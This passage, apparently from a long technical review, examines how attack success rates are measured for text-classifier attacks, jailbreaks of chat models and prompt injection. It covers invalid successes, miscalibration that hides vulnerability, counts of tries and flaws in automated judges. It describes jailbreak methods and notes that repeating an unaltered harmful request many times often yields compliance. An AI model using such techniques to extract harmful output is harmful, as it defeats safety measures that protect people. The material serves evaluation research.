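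Deliberate manipulation can distort a judge's verdict further. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes phrases that sharply raise a language model's score wherever they appear, without improving the text. It also covers work in which a lone colon or the words "Thought process:" often received a favourable verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested language-model judges against 15 attacks and 8 defences and found that their robustness depended heavily on the prompt template and the choice of judge model. An attack that can only swap words has fewer ways to use such tricks than one that can rewrite or add whole sentences.

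The usual remedy is to use one judge to guide the attack and another to count the successes. Zhou and colleagues did this, but their second judge, GPT-4, had also produced the training labels for the first. Any kind of bad swap that GPT-4 tends to miss could therefore pass both. Human ratings of the constrained attack's successes would have been a better test than human ratings of ordinary ones.

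### Checking the claim fact by fact

Later work applies the correction to attacks that rewrite whole sentences. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that decide whether a piece of evidence refutes a claim. An attacker rewrites a false claim so that the program no longer classifies it as refuted. The rewrite is valid only if it makes the same false claim.

One false claim was "Danger UXB is a desk", and the evidence described it as a British television series. GPT-4.1 rewrote the claim as "Danger UXB is a television series". The fact-checking program correctly stopped labelling the claim as refuted, but this counted as a successful attack under the usual success rate.

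AtomEval breaks the original claim into small facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date or the word "only". A program checks whether each fact still follows from the rewrite, with separate rules for dates and quantities. A rewrite may add information, but it fails if it drops or weakens any part of the original claim.

Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and the smaller open model Mistral-7B rewrite 400 false claims in five styles. In the omission style, which aims to weaken or leave out facts, Mistral-7B's rewrites had a 78.40% success rate on the claims that a checker based on Google's Gemma-7B had originally got right. After the validity check the rate was 0.27%, or one claim out of 375. In a style that adds complications to the claim, Mistral-7B had a higher success rate than GPT-4.1 against a BERT checker, 90.03% to 57.10%, but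 a lower one when only valid rewrites counted, 15.11% to 51.66%. Filtering by sentence similarity was again no substitute for checking validity. For GPT-4.1's omission rewrites, a similarity filter lowered the success rate on the Gemma checker only from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the validity check lowered it to 2.13%.

To test the check, Cen and colleagues had two expert annotators label 400 of the rewrites. Of the rewrites the check accepted, 81% were valid, and it accepted 94% of all the valid ones. When the check skipped the breakdown into facts and judged validity directly from the full texts, only 60% of the rewrites it accepted were valid. The full check's errors hardly matter for a fall from 78.40% to 0.27%, but they could change which of two attacks with similar corrected rates ranks higher.

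These rewrites came from a single attempt without feedback, so the process did not include a search for the check's mistakes. A small repair experiment came closer to such a search. Cen and colleagues took 40 invalid successes, told GPT-4.1 what the check had found wrong with each, and asked for a minimal correction. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the fact-checking program, so most of the original successes had evidently depended on changing the claim.

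### Corrections left out of the headline figure

Other recent papers use a language model to check the successful examples but don't correct the success rate. Guo and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave the correct original label to 66.2% of LBA's successful short film reviews at the smallest query budget, 87.4% of its AG News articles and 94.7% of its Yelp reviews. Multiplying these shares by the published success rates against BERT gives about 60% instead of 90.7% for the short reviews, 68% instead of 78.0% for AG News, and 92% instead of 97.1% for Yelp. The correction for short reviews is somewhat too large, because GPT-4o also mislabelled some of the unaltered reviews.

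GPT-4o also reported whether it could fully understand each text. For AG News, it reported fully understanding only 15.5% of LBA's texts, although it labelled 87.4% of them correctly. Papers that give a validity rate therefore need to state the question that the judge answered.

*S1-Evo* (2026) reports an attack for which the correction is small. The attack adds misleading content to the input and leaves the original material in place. GPT-5 and two other recent models reviewed 400 successful attacks, 100 from each of four benchmarks, and judged that the correct answer had survived in 96.75% of them on average. This fits the human ratings for RobTest, in which small amounts of irrelevant text seldom made an example invalid. The three judges might be misled by the same content as the models under attack, and a sample labelled by people would show whether they are.

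## Low success rates that do not show robustness

The corrections so far have mostly lowered published success rates, but some rates are too low to begin with, because an attack also fails when its search misses an alteration that would have fooled the model. In research on image classifiers, one form of this problem is called gradient masking, in which the model's gradients give the attacker's search no useful direction although adversarial examples exist nearby. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes it as one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and is later broken. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, produced the same effect in text classifiers by changing only how confident the classifiers were.

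### How extreme confidence misleads a search

Falls in the model's confidence guide TextFooler and similar attacks, so if the confidence barely moves, they have nothing to follow.

A classifier first computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then turns the logits into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in a label = exp(its logit ÷ T) ÷ sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all labels

T is the temperature, normally 1. A low temperature pushes the confidence in the top label towards 100%, and a high one pushes the probabilities of all the labels closer together. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it correctly labels 80% of the texts on which it is 80% confident. Changing the temperature can ruin the calibration, but it never changes which label has the highest logit. The model gives every possible text the same label as before, so its robustness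 doesn't change.

Suppose the correct label's logit is 4 points above the other label's, which gives a confidence of 98.2%. Deleting an important word cuts the gap to 2 points and the confidence to 88.1%, a drop that any attack would detect. At a temperature of 0.1, the gaps become 40 and 20, and both confidences exceed 99.999999%. Software that stores about seven digits records both as 100%, so the attack cannot distinguish the important word from an irrelevant one.

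Raina and colleagues attribute the effect to a very noisy signal. They compared how TextFooler ranked the words of each review for an ordinary model and for an overconfident copy of it. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. With only two labels, a new temperature would not change the order of the confidences in exact arithmetic, so rounding is probably the main cause of the noise.

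### Rescaling the confidence before the attack

An attacker who can see the logits can undo this by rescaling them. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that best fitted the correct labels of a set of ordinary texts, attacked the rescaled model, and then gave the resulting texts to the original model. Any text that fools one model also fools the other, because both always choose the same label.

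They tested this on short film reviews with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Besides the overconfident copy, they tested a model trained with DDi-AT, an adversarial training method that had shown promise on images. They report after-attack accuracy, which converts to these success rates:

| Attack | Ordinary model | Overconfident copy | Copy after rescaling | DDi-AT | DDi-AT after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
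| TextFooler | 80.0% | 38.9% | 80.0% | 35.7% | 79.1% |
| PWWS | 77.0% | 33.4% | 77.0% | 30.5% | 73.7% |
| DeepWordBug | 77.4% | 26.3% | 75.7% | 24.1% | 74.0% |
| BAE | 64.7% | 57.6% | 64.7% | 55.4% | 63.8% |

TextFooler's success rate halved when a model was made overconfident without changing any of its predictions, and rescaling fully restored the rate. On AG News, the rate fell from 66.3% on the original model to 9.6% on the overconfident copy, a drop that most readers would attribute to an excellent defence.

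Extreme underconfidence had a weaker effect. When the average confidence was 50.00007%, DeepWordBug's success rate fell from 77.4% to 63.8%, and ordinary rescaling hardly raised it. Raina and colleagues then searched directly for the temperature at which a trial attack did the most damage, which raised the rate to 75.3%. This search is slower, and a commercial service could more easily notice and block its many similar queries.

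Both methods need the logits, which a service may not return. An attacker without them can reuse texts that fooled another model. Texts that DeepWordBug made for the ordinary model fooled the DDi-AT model 44.8% of the time, whereas a direct attack on the DDi-AT model succeeded only 24.1% of the time. Reused texts also did better than direct attacks for TextFooler and PWWS, but not for BAE. Texts made for a different model should not normally succeed more often than a search aimed at the model itself, so such a result suggests that something has misled the search.

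### How much of the gain was real

Rescaling removed almost all of DDi-AT's apparent gain. DDi-AT seemed to lower TextFooler's success rate by 44 points, but after rescaling the difference was less than 1 point. For PWWS and DeepWordBug, the difference after rescaling was about 3 points, not much more than the variation between training runs.

Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to one step in training that rescales every model update to the same length. When they added that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, TextFooler's success rate fell to 46.7%. Rescaling the model's confidence raised the success rate to 78.8%. A researcher could therefore report a large improvement in robustness that comes from a detail of the training code.

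The illusion can also reverse the ranking of two models. DDi-AT builds its training examples in several steps, and Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps. PWWS succeeded on 30.5% of reviews against the three-step version and 54.5% against the seven-step version, so the three-step version looked far more robust. After rescaling, the rates were 73.7% for the three-step version and 64.6% for the seven-step version.

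Conventional adversarial training gave smaller gains, but rescaling did not remove them. Training on DeepWordBug's misspellings cut that attack's success rate from 77.4% to 57.0% and TextFooler's from 80.0% to 74.3%.

Raina and colleagues also found a use for temperature in training. Setting it to 200 makes the labels look almost equally likely, so the model has to learn logits that are much further apart. In tests after rescaling, this training lowered TextFooler's success rate from 78.8% to 69.4% and DeepWordBug's from 76.2% to 59.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1 point. They call this gain genuine, and it did survive the check that exposed DDi-AT, though a stronger search might still shrink it. The rates also include invalid successes, because all the attacks used TextAttack's default settings and nobody checked the altered texts.

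### A stronger search in a checked attack space

Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, first addressed the validity of the altered texts. They examined texts that TextFooler's rules allow and found that many were unreadable or had a new correct label. In a film review, for example, changing "compelling" to "unconvincing" changed the correct label. In a passage from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, "It has no prime factors" became "It has no incipient factors", which made the question about prime factors unanswerable.

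They therefore built a narrow attack space. An attack could replace at most about a tenth of the words, using synonyms from GeneticAttack's dictionary. Each swap had to keep the part of speech, score at least 0.7 for similarity over a 15-word window, and not make the text much less predictable to the language model GPT-2. In BoolQ, attacks also could not change the main words that the passage shared with the question.

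To check the space of permitted swaps, 25 graduate students in language processing answered the original questions, versions with random permitted swaps, and versions produced by an attack. Two students saw each version, and no student saw two versions of the same question. The table shows how often they were right.

| Version of the text | IMDB | BoolQ | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 89.0% | 97.0% |
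| Randomly altered | 98.0% | 91.5% | 96.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.0% | 83.5% | 94.4% |

Random swaps barely changed the students' scores, so the space as a whole was sound. The swaps chosen by the attack lowered their scores by 2 to 5.5 points, as expected, because the search favours whatever lowers the model's confidence. The drop for successful attacks may be larger, since Ivgi and Berant do not say whether the students saw only those. If the sample included failed attempts, and those did not mislead any students, about 15% of the successes on BoolQ and a little over 20% on SST-2 could be invalid.

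Ivgi and Berant then compared searches over the same space of altered texts. TextFooler's search ranks the words once and works down the list without revisiting earlier swaps. Their best-first search keeps every altered text it has tried, always extends the one on which the model's confidence in the correct label is lowest, and ranks the words again after each swap. In their illustration, one first swap lowers the confidence to 0.60 and another only to 0.65. Only the second leads to texts that fool the model, so a search that commits to the first fails, while best-first search can go back and try the second.

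The next table gives the success rates against ordinarily trained models, with 2,000 queries per text. They again follow from the published accuracies.

| Search | IMDB (BERT) | BoolQ (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.7% | 26.5% |
| TextFooler's | 24.8% | 19.9% |
| GeneticAttack's | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Best-first | 46.6% | 40.6% |

Best-first search roughly doubled TextFooler's success rate on both datasets, and on BoolQ even random swaps beat TextFooler's search. In the 2020 reevaluation, TextFooler's search had trailed GeneticAttack's by only a few points, so how much a weak search lowers the success rate depends on the attack space. The IMDB rate rose to 55.9% when a review counted as broken if either TextFooler's search or best-first search succeeded, so the best single search was still missing vulnerable reviews.

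A weak search also makes a defence designed against it look more robust than it is. Ivgi and Berant retrained BERT on TextFooler's examples for IMDB. Its after-attack accuracy rose by 7.3 points when they tested it with TextFooler's search but by only 2.6 points with best-first search, and it fell by 5.4 points with random swaps. (They trained this model only once.) When they instead generated new best-first examples throughout training, accuracy rose under all four searches and the combined IMDB success rate fell from 55.9% to 16.2%, but training took 270 times as long.

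### More search on recent models

Search budgets still determine attack results in 2026. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked retrievers, which find relevant passages for a query. Their attack makes crude edits to an irrelevant passage, such as misspelling or duplicating words, and succeeds if the passage then ranks first. Such edits rarely make a passage relevant, so invalid successes are much less of a concern.

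With a moderate search, the attack succeeded 72.16% of the time against an ordinary retriever and 9.28% of the time against one trained on such edits. A search that could try 16 times as many texts raised these rates to 99.66% and 78.01%. The training helped, since the attack needed about four times as many steps on average against the trained retriever, but it eliminated relatively few successful attacks.

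Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of giving a search more paraphrases to choose from. With four paraphrases per sentence, the search flipped a financial sentiment classifier's prediction for about 11% of sentences. This rose to 31% with 25 paraphrases and 39% with all the available paraphrases, usually about 35. An automatic similarity score was the only check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. They conclude that researchers should report a failed attack together with the search used, and not as evidence of general robustness.

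### Attacks disagree about which inputs are easy

An input that is fragile under one attack is not necessarily fragile under another. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) ranked texts by the smallest change each attack needed to fool a model. The rankings from TextFooler and BAE were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.17 across three models and two datasets.

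In tests against BERT on film-review sentences, TextFooler succeeded on 80.7% of the sentences, IGA on 80.6%, PWWS on 78.2% and BAE on 63.9%, but at least one of the four attacks succeeded on 96.1%. If the other three had succeeded only where TextFooler did, the combined figure would have been 80.7%. If the attacks' failures had been independent, it would have been 99.7%. So 3.9% of the sentences resisted all four attacks, but another attack succeeded on most of the sentences that TextFooler failed on.

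Search is only part of the reason. The attacks also use different replacement words and constraints, which Raina and Gales consider the main cause. The combined rate also counts invalid successes, so BERT's true vulnerability may be well below 96.1%. Still, TextFooler's failure on a sentence is weak evidence that the sentence is safe from other attacks.

Raina and Gales also trained a small network to predict which sentences TextFooler could flip with slight changes. The network predicted this better than the usual method, which relies on the target model's confidence, even for a model not used in its training. But it did no better than confidence at predicting which sentences another attack, BAE, could flip. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attack, and changing the attack can affect it as much as changing the model.

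### Fitting the search to the model

Reusing one model's adversarial texts to test others saves effort, but the first model gets a harder test because the texts were made to fool it. *DecisionRobust* (2026) reports attacks built on one classifier and tried on five others without further search. On 50 sentences from SST-2, the success rate after a check on the labels was 73.5% for the first model and between 16.7% and 38.8% for the other five. Those five may be just as vulnerable to texts made to fool them.

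Without the label check, the gap was much smaller, with success rates of 93.9% on the first model and 64.6% to 77.6% on the others. The check confirmed 78% of the successes on the first model but only 26% to 50% of those on the others. Invalid texts probably transfer better than valid ones, which was also the concern about AdvGLUE's transfer filter.

A low attack success rate is good evidence of robustness only if people have checked the attack space and the search was strong enough for the model being tested. Raina and colleagues adapted the search to each model but did not check the attack space. Ivgi and Berant checked it, but their search could cover only a tiny part of it on long texts, because an IMDB review had about 10^64 permitted versions.

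Their SST-2 result comes closest to meeting both conditions. The SST-2 sentences had about 28 permitted versions on average, so 2,000 queries were enough to try every version of most of them. The two searches together succeeded on only 12.4% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. They tested only a few dictionary synonyms, not misspellings or rephrasing. Within those limits, the low rate is hard to attribute to a failure of search, because an attack that tries every version does not need the model's confidence to guide it.

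## Jailbreak success rates and how attempts are counted

Researchers who attack chat models still report an attack success rate, but they now count the harmful requests that the model complies with. They start with a list of requests that the model is meant to refuse, then alter each request or the way the model generates its response. A judge decides whether the response complies, and the rate is normally the share of requests for which the judge finds a success.

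A chat model doesn't choose from a short list of labels, so an altered request has no original label to preserve. Validity depends instead on whether complying with the request would be harmful and whether the response does what the request asked. Altering a request can keep the model from doing what was asked. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. Of the 50 responses they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. The model probably thought its task was to translate, so the alteration had changed the request, much as a bad synonym changes a review.

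Unlike most tests of classifiers, jailbreak tests often include requests that the model would have complied with even without an attack. Chat models also choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, whereas a classifier normally gives the same text the same label every time. The number of tries therefore affects the success rate of a jailbreak even if the attacker repeats the same prompt.

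### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare an attack's success rate to a survival rate in a clinical trial. Doctors use the trial's survival rate mainly to predict how other patients would do. Likewise, a success rate on 100 requests is useful as an estimate of how often the attack would succeed on other requests of that kind.

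To make clear exactly what a jailbreak success rate estimates, researchers have to define what counts as a harmful response, the range of requests an attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker can see and change. They also need a rule for combining several tries at the same request into one success or failure. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often leave this rule unclear and that the published code often omits the calculation.

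They then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first is conceptual coherence: the two quantities being estimated must be comparable. For example, two-year survival on one drug is not comparable with three-year survival on another, however large the trial. The second is measurement validity: each rate must accurately measure its quantity. A rate fails this condition if complying with the requests would do no harm, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one model or attack than on another. Larger samples and significance tests do not fix either problem, because they deal only with chance variation.

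An earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova et al., 2024), took the stricter position that researchers generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems.

### One try against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is Huang and colleagues' 2023 comparison of two attacks. Generation exploitation, which Huang and colleagues proposed, leaves the request unchanged and varies how the model generates its response. GCG, an earlier attack, adds text to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, generation exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%, according to the same judge.

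But the two attacks got very different numbers of tries. GCG revised each request over 500 steps, and Huang and colleagues collected a single response to the final version. For generation exploitation, they collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring program picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. The 31% is therefore the share of requests on which a single try succeeded, while the 89% is roughly the share on which at least one of 392 tries did.

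The effect of extra tries is easy to calculate for a single request. Let p be the chance that one try succeeds, so that each try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself K times, or (1 − p)^K. Therefore:

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success (p) and the attacker makes 392 tries (K), the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, so an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 on a request would almost certainly be recorded as a success. If p were the same for every request, a p of just 0.56% would be enough to produce the published 89%.

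Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same model with Huang and colleagues' 100 requests. A single response to an unaltered request succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings. With one try each, generation exploitation may therefore have been weaker than GCG, although the 20% and the 31% come from separate experiments. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, by collecting responses to 392 of its 500 versions of each request.

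Huang and colleagues had also claimed that certain settings make a model more vulnerable. To test this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses per request under each setting. The single-try success rate barely changed across settings, except when responses were most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose steadily as responses became more random. They conclude that the high rates came from combining random responses with many tries.

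### Why the average hides the effect of more tries

Two models with the same single-try attack success rate can have very different rates after repeated tries. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each try. After 49 tries per request, it will have complied with practically every request. Another model always complies with 20 requests out of 100 and never with the other 80, so its rate is still 20% after 49 tries.

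More randomness moved the Llama model away from the second pattern. Its chance of complying fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for others. The average chance stayed about the same, but a small chance on each try adds up over 49 tries.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied this effect in data from earlier attacks on several chat models using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every try would fail fell exponentially as tries increased, as the formula predicts. The average success rate over all requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests had a very small chance of success per try. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it complied with every request within the number of tries allowed, so no resistant requests remained to slow the average down.

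Putting an average rate into the formula therefore overstates the effect of repeated tries whenever requests differ in difficulty. One example is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks of this kind on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. With a rate of 4.7%, the formula would predict 38% for ten tries and 99% for 100.

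A single try is also a poor test of any one attack. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, generated 384 attacks on a system built with GPT-4o and repeated each one 50 times, word for word. Many almost never succeeded, while others succeeded fairly often. A single-try test can therefore count an attack that rarely works as a success, or one that works fairly often as a failure.

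### Repeating the unaltered request

An attack that gets many tries should be compared with a baseline that gets the same number. Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in a large benchmark by Chu and colleagues, who tested 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Each method had about 50 tries per request, but the baseline was a single response to the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline rate was 31%, the best jailbreak reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

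Chouldechova and colleagues sent the benchmark's 160 unaltered requests to the same model (the 13B version, according to an appendix) 50 times each, with the randomness of its responses turned up. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. They suggest that even sophisticated jailbreaks may do no better than repeating the original request.

They warn against comparing the 83% directly with the 88% because they could not use Chu and colleagues' judge, although they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The baseline also used an unusually random setting, which an attacker may not be able to select on a commercial service.

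Nguyen and colleagues later repeated unaltered requests at a more ordinary level of randomness, sending each of 50 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. They compared several ways of judging the responses.

| How they judged the responses | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier released by Huang and colleagues | 80% |
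| Language model with detailed scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by one of the researchers | about 42% |

Chouldechova and colleagues got their 83% using Huang and colleagues' classifier. If the classifier was as lenient in their study as it was here, the true figure could be much lower. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent responses among the supposed successes, and a more random setting would probably produce more of them.

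Even so, a 42% success rate is high for a test with no attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 requests to the model once each, none succeeded according to any of the three automated judges. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request consistently. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that if an attack gets five tries, the unaltered request should also get five.

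Unequal numbers of tries can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested Rewriting and DeepInception on Vicuna 7B, an open model. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but Rewriting could collect up to 25 responses per request while DeepInception collected one. When both could collect up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and Rewriting on 16%. The number of tries may not explain the whole reversal, because the new limit also reduced Rewriting from five separate searches to one. In 2020, Morris and colleagues found a similar reversal between TextFooler and GeneticAttack when they gave both attacks the same constraints.

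Researchers can also gain extra tries by running several versions of one attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran nine versions of the PAIR attack on Mistral 7B, using 100 requests. The versions succeeded on 39.7% of requests on average, and the best one succeeded on 69%. For 88% of the requests, at least one version succeeded. Maple and colleagues want papers to report all three figures, because the best version's rate overstates the typical result and understates how many requests are vulnerable.

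The labels in published papers do not always make clear what a rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues note that one paper uses "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds, while another uses it for the success rate of the best single version.

Maple and colleagues attribute the gap between 69% and 88% to different versions succeeding on different requests, but some of it may come from having more tries. In the shortest form of the attack, three versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. If all the requests were equally difficult, three independent tries with those chances would give 49%. Running the best version three times would help separate the two explanations.

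### Harmless requests in tests of harm

The single-try baselines in Chu and colleagues' benchmark ranged from 31% to 52% across models. In some categories, including adult content, they reached 80–94%. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, so the high rates don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. Some of the requests listed under adult content were questions about how subscriptions to adult websites work or how performers manage their online presence.

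The benchmark has ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of large AI companies. Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten requests in the political activities category with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning and campaign materials aimed at particular groups. They judged that complying with one request would clearly violate the policy, that seven requests were borderline and that two were clearly harmless.

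Most of the ten requests asked whether the model could help with something but gave too little detail for it to do so. A model could say yes and ask for more information, and a judge might count this as compliance. One request for campaign materials did not mention politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading because most of the successes could not have been clear violations of OpenAI's policy.

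As with invalid texts in attacks on classifiers, a model that behaved perfectly would still be marked as failing. If it answered the two harmless requests and refused the other eight, its success rate in this category would be 20%. If it also answered the borderline ones, the rate would be 90%. It could score 0% only by refusing the harmless requests.

Comparing success rates between categories has a similar problem, even when every request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to giving students a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate exam in another. A higher success rate for crime than for hate speech may mean only that the crime requests were easier to get answered.

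They reviewed only ten requests in detail and judged these themselves, so their review does not show how common harmless requests are in other benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues' study uses 50 requests from a different list, AdvBench. Most are plain requests for help with a crime or another serious harm.

The 83% for repeated sampling also comes from Chu and colleagues' 160 requests. Because some of those requests are harmless, 83% is a poor estimate of how often asking again can get the model to do harm. The harmless requests don't make the comparison with the jailbreaks unfair, since the jailbreaks were tested on the same list.

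### Attackers who keep trying

Counting many tries is reasonable when an attacker can make them. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, argue that attackers can automate thousands of tries, so the rate after many tries measures risk more faithfully than the single-try rate. This is compatible with the argument of Chouldechova and colleagues, who object to comparing a best-of-392 rate with a single-try rate. Comparing two clearly labelled best-of-392 rates would avoid that problem.

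The choice of K, the number of tries allowed, can decide which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. ADV-LLM had the higher success rate with one try, but an attack that makes small random changes to the text had overtaken it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the rates were 75.2% for ADV-LLM and 92.6% for the random changes. A curve of success rate against number of tries would show this reversal, which can't be seen from the rates at a single K.

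Running 1,000 tries per request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a way to predict the result from a smaller number, n:

predicted rate after N tries = 1 − (1 − rate after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

α is estimated from how much the chance of success varies between requests. A low α means that many requests are very resistant, so the success rate rises more slowly with extra tries. If an attack succeeds on 70% of requests after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the predicted rate after 1,000 tries is 88%.

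In tests by Feng and colleagues, their formula's predictions for 1,000 tries, based on results from 100, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Predictions from a simpler method were off by 12.04 points. That method calculates 1 − (1 − p)^K for each request, where p is the observed success rate and K is the number of tries, so it treats any request that resisted all 100 tries as unbreakable. Feng and colleagues' formula assumes that the share of unbroken requests falls along a curve called a power law. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) presents evidence that real success rates do not follow a clean power law, so predictions far beyond the number of tries tested may be less accurate.

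Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker can recognise which response worked. When Chouldechova and colleagues had a scoring program choose one response, instead of counting a success if the judge found one among any of the responses, the attack success rate fell only modestly. However, Huang and colleagues had trained the scoring program in the same way as the judge, so both may mistake the same useless responses for successes. False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts, as with the validity scorer AVLLM.

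Anthropic now publishes prompt injection results for different numbers of tries. VentureBeat reports that, without additional safeguards, one attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time with a single try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. With safeguards, the rate after 200 tries was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries. Success rates for this model should therefore be reported with the number of tries, the environment and the safeguards.

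In a later test, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Both models had the same test and number of tries, so their rates are much easier to compare than those of GCG and generation exploitation.

Even a large jailbreak test may allow few tries per request. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of attempts against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests, with an independent recheck of every apparent success. If spread evenly, the attempts would amount to between 3 and 16 tries per request for each model and attack family. If a request had a 0.2% chance of success per try, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of at least one success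 in 16 independent tries and about a 54% chance in 392.

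## Automated judges and false successes in jailbreak tests

Two attacks that get the same number of tries can still have misleading success rates if the judge makes mistakes. A judge can flag a failed attack as a success, or miss a real success. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the two errors combine when each request gets one response:

measured success rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, the share of responses that are real successes. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge flags. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags. Real successes add TPR × a to the measured rate, and failed attacks add FPR × (1 − a).

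In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. It still measures 46% for one system and 60% for the other. Those figures imply these error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
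| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but on System A it mostly misses successful attacks, while on System B it mostly counts failed attacks as successes. Reporting its overall accuracy would therefore not reveal that it underestimates the attack success rate for System A and overestimates it for System B.

The same judge can also overstate a low success rate and understate a high one. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyze a judge with System B's error rates. When the true rate is 75%, its false alarms and misses cancel out, so it overstates rates below 75% and understates rates above it. The distortion is largest for well-defended models. If attacks actually succeeded 2% of the time, the measured rate would be about 31%.

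Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases of uneven errors. Two judges often mistook a safe way of responding used by Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of nonsense to a request may also cause more false alarms, because they tend to produce confused responses. The judge that Huang and colleagues built for their 2023 study flagged responses containing only special markers, such as the one for the end of a text, until they filtered those responses out.

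### Answers that comply but are useless

A judge's error rates make sense only if researchers have defined a real success. The simplest judges search a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and count a success if they find none. Souly, Lu and colleagues argue in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) that this definition produced many of the near-100% success rates in early papers. One paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, most responses were vacuous or incoherent.

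Their own judge, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the response refuses the request and how specific and convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The other two ratings run from 1 to 5 and are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a vague and unconvincing answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

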